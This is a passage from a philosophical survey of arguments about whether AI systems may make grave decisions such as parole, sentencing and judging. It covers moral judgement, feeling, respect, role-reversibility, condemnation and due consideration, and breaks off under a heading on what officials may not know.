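John Danaher, a legal scholar, sets out the first argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). Its first premise is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles, since programmers have to give the machine step-by-step instructions. The second premise is that nobody can do this, so machines cannot exercise moral judgement. For the second premise, Purves and his colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that however subtle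 a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. For example, a parole board might resolve to halve the weight of any offence committed before eighteen, and then meet a man who at seventeen spent a year planning a murder. Purves and his colleagues do not say what moral judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they think no programmed machine could have any of these.

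Danaher finds the second premise plausible but far from certain, and attacks the first because programmers can have a machine work out its own principles from many sample cases instead of writing the principles themselves. This objection has become much stronger since 2015, because developers of language models do not write rules for each moral question a user might raise.

A trained model is still a very long list of numbers and operations, which could be called a kind of code. But if any physical process that follows fixed laws counts as a code, the workings of a judge's brain may count as one too, so the argument fails to separate machines from people. If "code" instead means principles that a person could state and apply, a learned system does not need one, and the argument does not apply to it.

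Machines might make better decisions than people even if they lack moral judgement. Danaher imagines a soldier of sound judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine without judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his colleagues accept that machines may make fewer errors of fact and execution. Their second argument is that even then, a machine would not be acting for the right reasons. They think whoever makes a life-or-death decision should do so for the reasons that make it right. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states, such as beliefs and desires, or the attitude that something counts in favour of an action. They argue that machines have none of these states and so cannot act for any reason.

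They support the first of these premises with two examples. A racist enlists in a just war and kills only enemy soldiers whom he is permitted to kill, but does so out of hatred. A sociopath fights by the rules and feels nothing about the lives he takes. Most people would be troubled by a government policy of recruiting either. The racist is a poor model for a machine because he acts for bad reasons, while they hold that a machine doesn't act for reasons at all. The sociopath is a closer match, but people may distrust him because they fear what he will do when nobody is watching. A reader who manages to believe that he will always behave may feel less troubled.

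Purves and his colleagues accept that their objection can be outweighed, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine sophisticated enough to spare civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the sophisticated one chooses whom to kill. Similarly, a language model used in a parole system would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to a lottery. A supporter of the claim can readily accept this, because a lottery is not presented as a judgment of anyone.

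### Feeling

Two of the same philosophers, Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions depend on. Carissa Véliz (2021), a philosopher at Oxford, bases her argument in *Moral zombies* on feeling. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz concludes that neither such a creature nor an algorithm could be a moral agent.

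Véliz argues that a moral reason must matter to the agent who acts on it. Nothing can matter to a being that values nothing, and a being that has never felt pleasure or pain cannot value anything. Algorithms do not feel, so she concludes that they cannot act for moral reasons. A robot might carry a woman's shopping because its makers programmed it to help people with heavy loads. But it does not know what aching arms feel like, so on her view it is following an instruction rather than acting for the reason that the woman is struggling. If someone asks a zombie that has never felt pain to get off her foot because it hurts, it is unclear that the zombie would move for that reason.

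According to Véliz, a decider who has a sense of what pleasure and pain are like does not also need to have had the same experience as the person affected. Someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour, so a board member need not have been to prison.

But feeling might be necessary for caring about a reason without being necessary for grasping it. Véliz discusses psychopaths, who can talk about moral arguments and report what other people think is wrong, but feel no guilt or sympathy. She concludes that they do not appreciate moral reasons, and that feeling pleasure and pain is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Purves and his colleagues adopt a similar view, though they note that the evidence also fits the reading that psychopaths recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. If that reading is right, a psychopathic judge could grasp and explain why another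 year in prison is a serious thing to impose, but not care about it.

Some philosophers would deny that a judge who grasps moral reasons without caring makes moral judgements in the full sense. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment*, for example, describes moral judgements as the place "where thought becomes practical". But a more ordinary case counts against building care into the claim. After thirty years, a parole board member may have stopped caring about the prisoners who come before him, while still seeing exactly which considerations matter and deciding accordingly. A prisoner might wish for someone warmer, but it is hard to say that he has not understood her case. A supporter of the claim who wants to exclude him needs a different and more demanding claim, to be judged by an agent that cares.

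Véliz expects functionalists to object that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. Her first reply is that algorithms follow stand-ins for moral reasons, and these fail in unusual cases. For example, a robot that avoids making people cry will not vaccinate children. This is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it would not apply to a machine that made none. Her second reply is that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame. That may be a good reason not to call a machine a moral agent, but it is not evidence about whether the machine understands anything.

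Some of Véliz's description also fits older systems better than current ones. She writes that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but language models often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. Véliz could say that the argument is just another input, and that the model does not respond to it as a reason. The case against machines would then rest on the link between feeling and valuing, because their behavior no longer separates them so clearly from people.

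### A decision of one's own

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks machines lack something other than feeling in general. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow 2021) builds on the work of the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who held that ethics is personal in a way that science is not.

Sparrow's main example is a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, his father's organs could save three people, and if they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam installs an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with a man who uses an app to work out compound interest and another who trusts a mechanic about his car. He considers those two sensible but Adam shallow, because Adam has handed over a decision that only he could make.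 If the decision turns out badly, any remorse Adam feels will be about what he did, not about the app.

Sparrow argues that moral advice carries weight partly because of the adviser's life, which is why the same sentence can be profound from one person and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life to give its words that weight. Sparrow also argues that a machine cannot face a dilemma as its own, because we cannot make sense of guilt ruining its life or forgiveness transforming it. Sparrow adds that no amount of output could remove our doubts about a machine's inner states, whereas we ordinarily see people's feelings in their faces and bodies.

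The example of Adam fits parole awkwardly. Adam is deciding about his own father, and another man in his place would in a sense face a different decision. A parole board member holds an office, and part of the point of an office is that any competent holder should decide the case in much the same way. A prisoner would have reason to worry if the board member told her that his decision was deeply personal. She also usually knows nothing about his life, so his life can hardly be what gives his written reasons authority over her.

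Remorse is a better fit. If the board kept her in prison for a year because it misread her file, she could reasonably want somebody to be sorry for it. But this looks like a demand for someone who can answer for the decision, and it does not show that grasping reasons requires the capacity for remorse. Sparrow's point about faces also concerns when people are justified in attributing feelings to a machine. The machine might understand the file even if they have no such justification.

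### The syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a legal philosopher at Yale Law School, asks what an AI judge's decisions are based on and sets aside the question of what machines can feel or understand.

He imagines two unusual judges. A Martian physicist knows the position of every particle and uses the laws of physics to predict which ink marks a human judge would have put on the page. A syntax monster predicts the same words from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both reach the same decision as the human judge, ordering Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why he should. If they tell him what their decisions were based on, the Martian must talk about particles and the monster about patterns of characters. Neither answer attempts to justify the payment, whereas a human judge's rationale would, even if it were a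 bad one.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that judges should base their decisions on considerations that could in principle justify them, and that AI systems, however advanced, base their outputs on correlations, which cannot justify anything. On this view, an AI judge's decisions lack a proper basis even when every word is right. The objection does not cover all prediction. The monster could replace an economist who writes market forecasts, because a forecast needs no moral basis.

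Ebrahimi Afrouzi directs part of his argument at the test in Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots*, where software competes with human judges at writing opinions. He replies that the software's opinion contains only justifying reasons, which somebody reading a bare verdict could have supplied afterwards. In many cases, he argues, several outcomes are defensible, and one is right partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law review article, makes a narrower complaint about language models that interpret the law. It calls their current work "Potemkin interpretation", a façade with nothing behind it, and argues that the models' supporters have no convincing account of what makes words on a page a legitimate act of interpretation.

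Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to suppose that the monster understands every sentence it writes, and that machines may become conscious. His objection is therefore to something like the judge whose understanding played no part in his decision. The objection is useful to supporters of the claim because it would still hold if feeling turned out to be irrelevant.

The argument's weak point is its second premise. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can decide only by correlation, then assumes that AI systems decide the same way. But how developers train a system does not settle how it works afterwards. A student who practises predicting her teacher's marks may find that the best method is to work out what makes an essay good. Similarly, a system that learns to predict judicial opinions might come to represent the considerations that judges respond to, and use them to reach its answer. Whether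 any system does so is an empirical question.

He considers the objection that human decisions rest on brain processes, which do not justify anything either. He answers that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, while statistical processing is at the same higher level as human reasoning. He adds that most philosophers deny that reasoning can be reduced to brain activity, whereas algorithms can be reduced to what happens in a computer's circuits. But if reasoning can arise from neurons that individually weigh no reasons, he needs a further argument to show that it could not also arise from statistical processing.

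### What a functionalist would accept

According to functionalism, a state counts as a mental state because of how it arises, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to, whatever it is made of. A functionalist about moral understanding would say that if a decider has an internal state that plays the same role as a good judge's grasp of why the old conviction counts for little, then the decider grasps this too. Hills's list is easy to read this way because it mentions neither feelings nor human beings.

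Functionalists need not accept Volokh's competition as a test. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looked it up when needed. The machine would pass any test of limited length, but nothing inside it would correspond to weighing one consideration against another. A functionalist can therefore say that two deciders with identical opinions differ in understanding, and agree with Ebrahimi Afrouzi about the monster while disagreeing with him about machines in general.

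The best-known argument against functionalism about understanding is John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching symbols, which lets him write replies that look like a native speaker's. He understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Functionalists usually answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand even though he does not. Philosophers still disagree about this, so the example does not settle whether machines could grasp moral reasons.

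If functionalism is right, a machine with the right internal organisation could satisfy the claim, so the decider would not have to be human. The critics' own arguments do not require a human either. Véliz allows that robots might one day have values of their own if they could feel, and Sparrow suspects that if something earned a place beside us in daily life, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

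A legislature that relied on this claim to require human deciders would be using humanity as a proxy for the ability to grasp and explain moral reasons, much as it uses age as a proxy for maturity in setting who may vote. A proxy can be a sensible rule if it picks out roughly the right group, but this one would also allow a judge to decide a case without opening the file.

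## The arguments from respect and from condemnation

A parole board may understand moral reasons while a scoring form does not, but the prisoner has a complaint about the form only if somebody owes her a decider who understands them. Some philosophers argue that using a decider without this understanding fails to respect her as a person. Others point out that criminal sentences express condemnation as well as impose hardship, and argue that only certain agents can condemn.

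### Recognition respect

In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that are both called respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone or of her qualities, which people earn to different degrees. Recognition respect is a readiness to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, as when an official lets the law determine what he may demand of people. Recognition respect for persons means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. A board member may be right to think badly of a woman who committed robbery, but he still owes her full recognition respect.

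This attitude suits the prisoner's complaint because it concerns how people reach decisions. Suppose one board denies her parole after asking whether public safety justifies taking another year of her life, and another denies it because the release hostel is short of beds and her case is the easiest to postpone. Both keep her in prison, but only the first gives any weight to her being a person.

Whether a machine could show respect depends partly on whether respect is an attitude or only a way of behaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) points out that people sometimes use the word for behaviour alone, as when they say that a virus does not respect borders. In that sense, a scoring program that never breaks the parole rules respects the prisoner's rights. But most discussions of respect for persons are about an attitude. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a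 teenager who despises adults behaves respectfully towards a friend's parents, without respecting them, because he wants to borrow their car.

Kriegel and Timmons observe in *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons* that analytic philosophers have described recognition respect almost entirely by its role in a person's thinking, and have said little about how it feels. If only that role matters, a machine could show recognition respect without feeling anything, provided that it took into account that the prisoner is a person and let this limit what it did to her. An argument against machine deciders therefore has to add something to Darwall's definition.

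### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, adds that somebody must take the decision on as his or her own. Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, is mainly concerned with people who already have duties to the person in front of them, such as a judge sentencing a defendant or a doctor treating a patient. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

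1. When a decision gravely affects someone's life or liberty, those responsible for deciding her case owe her recognition respect.
2. They give her this respect only if a moral agent bears the moral weight of the decision. That agent must appreciate what it means for this person's life, endorse it and take responsibility for it.
3. An AI system cannot bear this weight.
4. So if they leave the decision to an AI system, they do not give her the respect they owe her.
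5. So they wrong her, even if human experts agree that the decision is correct.

Susienka describes a judge who is still in the courtroom and still has duties to the defendant, but has stopped performing one of them. Reading out a system's result does not count as performing it, because the judge has not endorsed the result. This problem can arise even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike a "responsibility gap", the term philosophers use for cases in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. Susienka also thinks that a life-changing decision should weigh on whoever makes it, and writes "so much the worse for us" if it leaves us cold.

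For the third premise, Susienka relies partly on Sparrow and on Purves and his colleagues, and says that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotion and a human body. She particularly emphasizes shared vulnerability. A judge can fall ill, lose a child or go to prison, which helps the judge feel compassion for the people she sentences. Susienka accepts that AI systems are agents in a rudimentary sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they can take up a responsibility.

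She also argues that even if a machine could bear the weight, we would have to ask whether to hand it to an agent without the obligations that human beings have to one another. Engineers might one day make the third premise false, since it is about what machines can do, but this argument is about relationships, and a machine could fail that test however well it understood the prisoner's case.

Some human judges don't take their cases seriously either. Imagine one who calls defendants by their case numbers, looks at the clock while they speak and gives every one of them the correct sentence. By the second premise, he wrongs them all. Susienka can accept this, but then her argument supports a right to a decider who takes the case seriously, which a human judge may not do. One might even think him worse than a machine, because he could have respected the defendants and didn't bother, which is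 insulting, whereas it would be odd to feel insulted by a program.

The best reply is that the insult comes from the people who put the program in charge. A patient who learns from her surgeon by text message that her tumour is inoperable has no reason to resent the phone, but she may well resent the surgeon. Board members who owed the prisoner their attention and gave her a program instead have treated her similarly. But the patient would have less reason for resentment if the surgeon had sent a colleague who knew her case. The reply therefore assumes that the program is more like the phone than the colleague, which the third premise was supposed to show.

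Recognition respect also does not seem to require that the decision trouble anyone. A judge who considers everything that matters, decides justly and sleeps soundly seems to have given the defendant's personhood its proper weight. Darwall later came to think that a better account of respect would centre on the second-person standpoint, the point of view from which people make claims on one another. This supports the part of Susienka's second premise about responsibility, since a board that respected the prisoner in this way would treat her as entitled to demand an answer. It gives less support to the idea that a decision should trouble the person who makes it.

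An institution might also show respect through its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites laws against torture as expressing respect for persons, and slavery as an institution profoundly disrespectful of them. Suppose a legislature spends a year debating how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. It hears from victims and former prisoners, sets the limit in the prisoners' favour and has a program apply it. The legislators have thought hard about what another year in prison means and have publicly taken responsibility for their rule. A defender of the argument from respect would have to explain why someone must do this again for every prisoner.

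Susienka would answer that the legislators never considered this woman's life, and that responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody acknowledges having it. Yet some grave decisions do not seem to need anyone to consider the individual. Organ allocation schemes rank patients by published medical formulas, partly so that no doctor's sympathies can decide who gets the next liver. Such a scheme does not obviously disrespect the patient at the bottom of the list. Susienka's answer is more convincing for sentencing and parole, because the job of judges and parole boards is to consider one person's case. But the liver patient has as much dignity as the prisoner, so if only the prisoner has a complaint, it must rest more on the duties of the board's role than on dignity.

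Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance if the alternative is a long delay, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might reasonably choose an AI judge. The first concession is to be expected, since claims can be outweighed. The second is a little awkward for an argument from dignity, because agreeing to degrading treatment does not usually make it acceptable. It makes more sense if the prisoner has a claim to a decider who bears the weight of the decision, and can waive that claim.

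Susienka's argument supports only part of the claim. Grasping the reasons in a prisoner's case includes appreciating what is at stake for the prisoner, but a board member might vividly understand what a year in prison is like and still have no idea whether a fight justifies imposing one. Susienka also wants whoever makes the decision to communicate it, but does not say that they must justify it. She treats the lack of explanations as a separate and largely technical problem, and says that her objection would remain even if engineers solved it.

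Susienka makes a separate argument about the dignity of the people who hand decisions over. Judges who apply a law to real defendants keep asking whether the law and its punishments are right, and they may stop asking if a system applies it for them. She borrows the phrase "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy begins to fail when people feel their contribution makes no difference. She fears that citizens who leave grave decisions to machines will lose the ability to make such decisions and their faith in one another.

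This is partly a prediction, and it might be wrong. If software handled the routine cases, judges might think harder about the difficult ones. In any case, the loss would fall on judges and citizens, so it gives the prisoner no complaint of her own. She would have good reason to object if the board decided her case itself mainly to stay in practice.

### Judges who could be defendants

The American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that, as a principle of democratic government, people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts someone of robbery lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. This gives judging what they call a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic and makes a verdict part of citizens' rule over themselves.

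Their main example is the criminal jury. They think this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not say it is why juries arose. A machine that cannot be a defendant cannot take part in this kind of self-rule, so they suggest, half seriously, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

The principle applies only to whoever makes the final decision. In *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, Henderson thinks software might replace defence lawyers and even prosecutors within decades, as long as the judge or jury remains human or at least role-reversible.

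Most judges will never face anything like what they impose. A prosperous judge of sixty is unlikely to rob anybody, and if she did, she could afford a better lawyer than most of the people she sentences. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that what matters is whether the law applies to her, not how likely she is to break it. This is a good reply for robbery but not for immigration courts, because states do not generally deport their own citizens. A judge who is a citizen therefore rules on deportations without being subject to deportation herself.

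Supporters of role-reversibility could say that the principle covers only citizens judging citizens, but then it offers nothing to some of the people with the least power over their judges. They could instead say that immigration courts violate it, but then some human judges are no better than machines in this respect. Asylum applicants may in any case have more urgent complaints, such as inconsistency between judges. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a finding from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, that one American asylum judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. An applicant facing the stricter judge might prefer a consistent machine.

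In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role-reversibility is a means to other ends. Human judges may need it to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them without it. For example, if one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the cutter has a reason to make the pieces equal. The rule is unnecessary if a machine cuts the cake equally. Similarly, if judges should be subject to their own laws only so that they won't be cruel or careless, there is no need to subject a machine that is neither.

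This objection is strong if role-reversibility matters only because it makes judges behave better, but weaker if a verdict from one's equals is valuable in itself, as a vote is valuable even to someone who would be better governed by a wise monarch. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson seem to hold the second view, since they think the principle would still apply if machines were superior by every utilitarian measure. They then have to explain what the defendant gains from being judged by equals.

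One answer appeals to mercy. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. For Tasioulas, mercy means treating someone more leniently than she deserves out of charitable concern for her, perhaps because she has repented or grew up with abusive parents. A program could produce the same reduced sentence, but he thinks it would have a different significance because the program does not share the human condition from which the concern comes.

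The prisoner cannot complain merely because the board showed her no mercy, since, as Huq says, nobody owes her mercy. She could more plausibly claim that she is owed a decision-maker who can consider it. Similarly, a charity owes no applicant a grant, but an applicant may still object if the charity throws away her form unread. Whether a machine could consider mercy depends on whether it must feel concern or only recognise what calls for leniency, which is again the dispute about feeling.

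Apart from mercy, the role-reversibility argument has little to do with understanding. A juror who understands only half the evidence and gives no reasons for his verdict still passes its test, because he is as liable to prosecution as anyone else. A machine could grasp every moral reason in the case and explain them all to the defendant, but it would fail because it cannot be tried for robbery. The argument therefore supports human deciders because they belong to a community under law, which makes it closer to Eggert's democratic ground than to the claim to be judged by an agent that can grasp and explain moral reasons.

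### The process of judging

Tasioulas (2024) holds that processes matter as well as outcomes, and this view does not depend on whether the judge could be a defendant. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes by trial and error without listening or explaining anything, and hurries to the next patient. The other treats free people, learns from them and their friends, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they consent. Plato's speakers agree that the second is better. His patients may recover sooner, but the two doctors would still deal with their patients differently even if both had the same cure rate.

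Tasioulas's opponents want to compare only results. Volokh, who would judge an AI system by its opinions alone, accepts that it might not follow legal rules in any deep sense. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, advises people to ask what machines can deliver, not whether they work as judges do.

Tasioulas replies that at least three features of the process matter, the first of which is explainability. Litigants want to know why a court decided against them, partly so they can check and challenge the decision, and partly because an explanation gives them some assurance that the judge considered their arguments. Like Ebrahimi Afrouzi, he thinks a system can get the right result from considerations that could not justify it. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. Lex Machina, a commercial system, predicts the results of American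 patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using such things as the names of the judges and law firms.

The second is answerability. Tasioulas argues that punishing someone shows a kind of respect, because it treats her as responsible for what she did, unlike a small child or an animal. He tentatively suggests that full respect also requires a sentencer who can take responsibility for the sentence. The designers of an AI judge have some responsibility, but he considers it too remote and widely spread to replace a judge's direct responsibility in a particular case. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would choose an algorithm herself but reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even when they knew that an algorithm might make fewer mistakes.

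It may be a stretch to argue that because a court treats a woman as responsible, only a responsible agent can judge her. Treating her as responsible means taking a view about her, and it does not follow that only a responsible agent can hold that view or act on it. The argument needs a further premise, for example that holding someone responsible is something two parties do together, with one asking for an account and the other giving it.

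The third feature is solidarity, which Tasioulas elsewhere calls reciprocity. A judge applies public standards that citizens also understand and use to predict what officials will do, so both exercise the same rational capacities. A machine that could reason about the law and commit itself to it might take part in this kind of solidarity, which fits the claim well. But when Tasioulas turns to mercy, he relies on a shared human condition, which a machine could not gain by reasoning better. Solidarity of that kind requires the judge to be human, however much the judge understands.

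The same is true of all three of his features. An explanation of the right kind requires somebody to identify the reasons that justify the decision. Answerability requires a responsible agent, who might explain her decision poorly. Someone could accept all three features and still think that only explainability has much to do with grasping moral reasons.

Defenders of outcomes can also point out that many people get neither a good process nor a good result. Tasioulas mentions a backlog of 30 million cases in India. A litigant who waits ten years for a judge who can explain and answer for the decision might reasonably prefer a quick ruling from a machine. Tasioulas does not think that process settles the matter by itself, and he accepts that solidarity may be worth little or nothing where judges regularly misapply the law. His argument shows that outcomes are not all that counts, but it leaves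 open how much accuracy or speed a good process is worth.

### Condemnation

Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, supplies the premise on which Tasioulas's question about punishment depends. On his view, a criminal trial calls the defendant to answer a charge of wrongdoing before her fellow citizens. If the court convicts her, her punishment communicates censure that she is supposed to understand and, ideally, accept. Addressing someone in this way makes sense only if she can answer, which helps to explain why courts do not try people who are too ill to follow the proceedings.

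Duff's point is about the defendant, but a similar one seems to hold for the court. If I ask you to account for something you did and cannot understand your reply, I have not really called you to account. If a defendant says that she took the money because her brother's creditors had threatened him, the court has to see that this could be an excuse and then decide whether it is good enough. So Duff's view gives a reason for wanting a judge who can grasp moral reasons, not merely one who is responsible for the sentence. It does not show that the judge must be human, unless a defendant can answer only to fellow citizens and no machine could be one. Duff thinks that defendants answer to their fellow citizens, so membership also matters on his view.

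*Justice by Algorithm* (2023), an article on AI in criminal sentencing, makes a less demanding argument. It starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between punishments and mere penalties. A parking fine costs the driver money, but a prison sentence for murder also expresses the community's resentment and disapproval. Feinberg thought that expressing this disowns the crime in the community's name and shows victims that others take their rights seriously. If the courts let a racist attack go unpunished, people might conclude that the law tolerated it.

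Critics reply that a public statement could condemn the offender without locking her up. The article's argument can stand even if they are right. If prison is justified in some other way, such as by reducing crime, the judge still has to choose a sentence and can condemn the crime in doing so. For example, a judge can give a long sentence to tell people that a robbery was worse than most.

The central example compares two judges. Judge Judy considers each case and sets the sentence herself. Judge Joe always follows ProTRACTOR, an imaginary program that is exactly as good at sentencing as Judy, though he is free to ignore it. The argument is that when Joe gives one robber five years and another seven, the difference does not express a view that the second robbery was worse, because he has no such view.

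A critic might answer that Joe is responsible for the sentences because he chose to rely on the program. In reply, the article distinguishes two senses of responsibility. In one sense, people are responsible for whatever they deserve praise or blame for, and Joe might deserve blame if he knew the program was unreliable. In the other sense, which philosophers call attributability, people are responsible for actions that reflect their own values and judgement. Suppose ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have discovered in advance. Its sentences would be biased even if Joe was not, so they would not express his values. One could ask him to justify using the program, but not to justify each sentence as his own.

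If the judge in each case had to be responsible in this second sense, courts could use an algorithm only when judges understood its recommendations and then made up their own minds. This would be hard to achieve, because people trust automated advice too readily and companies may keep their methods secret. For example, the company behind COMPAS, a program that uses the answers to 137 questions to give American courts a risk score from one to ten, treats the details as a trade secret. But if any human being could take this responsibility, a private programmer could decide how severely the state condemns robbery, even though nobody would regard his opinion as the community's.

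The article's solution is a principle of "meaningful public control", which requires people with standing to act for the political community to keep moral responsibility for all sentencing decisions. They could be judges, or officials who design a sentencing algorithm, provided the officials understand it and follow the community's values. Private developers could also qualify under strict public specifications. A learned system is a problem because nobody wrote its rules, so its designers may not be responsible for what it recommends unless they can find out how it works.

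This principle rules out Joe's courtroom if ProTRACTOR comes from a company that no public body controls. But it would allow automated sentencing in which a public agency decides how much each feature of a robbery should add to the sentence, publishes its reasons and has a program calculate each sentence. It doesn't require anyone to grasp the moral reasons in a particular defendant's case, as long as the right people are responsible for the system.

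That may be too little for condemnation. The article quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that punishment is a way of telling an offender how wrong her act was, but the agency's officials have never heard of her act. They can condemn a type of robbery in advance, much as a legislature does when it sets a mandatory sentence. But if her crime has some feature they did not foresee, such as the threat to her brother, the program will sentence her for a robbery unlike the one she committed. Duff's view explains condemnation better because it requires someone to hear her answer before condemning her. A supporter of the claim should therefore prefer Duff's view to meaningful public control.

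Others may doubt that condemnation requires anyone to have the right thoughts about the case. Feinberg called punishment a conventional device, and conventions can operate without much thought. If a timer lowers a flag to half-mast, the flag still marks a death. A sentence that a program produced and a court announced might condemn the offender in the same way. The best reply is that someone had to decide that the death called for mourning, or the lowered flag would mean nothing. By the same reasoning, someone has to decide that robbery deserves condemnation, and how much. Condemnation would then still require responsible people, but they could make these decisions before the defendant was born.

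A callous judge is less of a problem for the argument from condemnation than for Susienka's argument, because a judge who despises the defendant can still condemn her crime with the community's full authority. An unjust state is a greater problem. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may have no standing to condemn them, and should use punishment only to contain violence. *Justice by Algorithm* answers that public control would still make such a state's hypocrisy easier to see. This is a good reason for public control, but it no longer concerns preserving condemnation.

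### Decisions outside the criminal courts

Condemnation covers verdicts and sentences, and probably some decisions outside the criminal courts. A medical board that strikes off a doctor for abusing patients condemns him, and so does a benefits agency that finds a claimant guilty of fraud. Refusing a claimant a benefit because her income is slightly too high does not condemn her, nor does refusing a patient a kidney because the operation would probably kill her. Neither person is accused of anything, so neither can complain that the wrong agent condemned her.

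Parole falls somewhere in between. The court condemned the prisoner's robbery when it sentenced her, and a board that refuses to release her because she has no work arranged is not condemning it again. But the board member also asked about the fight in her third year. If he wants her to account for it, he is calling her to answer in something like Duff's sense, and she can reasonably object if nobody on the board can understand what she says. If he only wants to know how likely she is to fight again, her answer is one more piece of evidence, and the argument from condemnation gives her no reason to insist on a particular kind of assessor.

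Susienka's argument applies to more cases because it does not depend on blame. The kidney patient's doctor has duties to her, and the refusal may decide whether she lives. She can therefore ask for someone who appreciates this and takes responsibility for the decision. But if the doctor does both and tells her only that the answer is no, neither respect as Susienka describes it nor condemnation explains why he owes her the reasons.

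## The argument from due consideration

In *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl describe a judge who decides bail by flipping a coin and openly says so. The defendant knows exactly why he is going to jail, but the judge still wrongs him, and would even if the coin happened to give the right answer.

Grant and his colleagues think this defendant is owed due consideration, which means that whoever decides his case must use a procedure that responds appropriately to his moral claims on how the decision is made. The coin responds to nothing about him. People who object to opaque systems often say that decision-subjects are owed transparency, but if that were all they were owed, this defendant would have no complaint. Grant and his colleagues think transparency matters because officials usually need it to give due consideration.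 Their argument starts from what the decider has to know, whereas the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation starts from what decision-subjects need to know to look after their own interests.

Grant and his colleagues draw two distinctions among a decider's duties. Substantive duties concern what she decides, such as the duty not to jail someone who poses no danger. Procedural duties concern how she decides, and the coin-flipping judge breaches these whichever way the coin lands. They also distinguish evidential duties, which concern finding out what the person is like, from practical duties, which concern deciding how to treat the person given what was found. A parole board breaches an evidential duty to a prisoner if it never opens her file, and a practical duty if it reads the whole file but gives no weight to how another year in prison would harm her.

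Applied to parole, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The board owes the prisoner due consideration.
2. If the board relies on a system to decide, it must know enough about the system to judge that it is reliable in her case, uses only evidence that the board may use, and gives her interests proper weight.
3. A board that relies on an opaque system does not know this.
4. So by relying on such a system, the board fails to give her due consideration.

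The conclusion is that there is a weighty reason against using opaque systems, though other reasons might outweigh it. Most of the dispute is about the second and third premises.

### Rule transparency

The board needs to know what Grant and his colleagues call the system's rules. A system is rule-transparent to someone who knows how it gets from the facts it receives to its results. Knowing this doesn't require the ability to read code. An engineer can have all of a neural network's code and still not know which facts in a file would raise the score.

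Their example is a risk assessment system with a hidden rule about anyone named Aloysius. Suppose the rule rates every Aloysius as dangerous, whatever else is in his file. The system could still have an excellent record. If one defendant in 10,000 has the name, a test on 5,000 defendants has about a 61 per cent chance of including no one called Aloysius. If it includes one, a single mistake will barely change the system's overall accuracy. A judge who knows only the overall accuracy has good reason to trust the system in general, but she cannot tell that its score is useless for the Aloysius in front of her. If she knew the rule, she would set the score aside.

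Officials can sometimes discover such rules without looking inside a system. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter, distinguishes three ways of assessing software: studying its internal mechanics, measuring its errors over many cases, and changing one fact at a time to see whether the result changes. The third method would expose the rule about Aloysius only if a tester thought to change the name. A complicated system may have thousands of equally odd rules, and testers are likely to check the facts they already suspect.

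### What an official may not know

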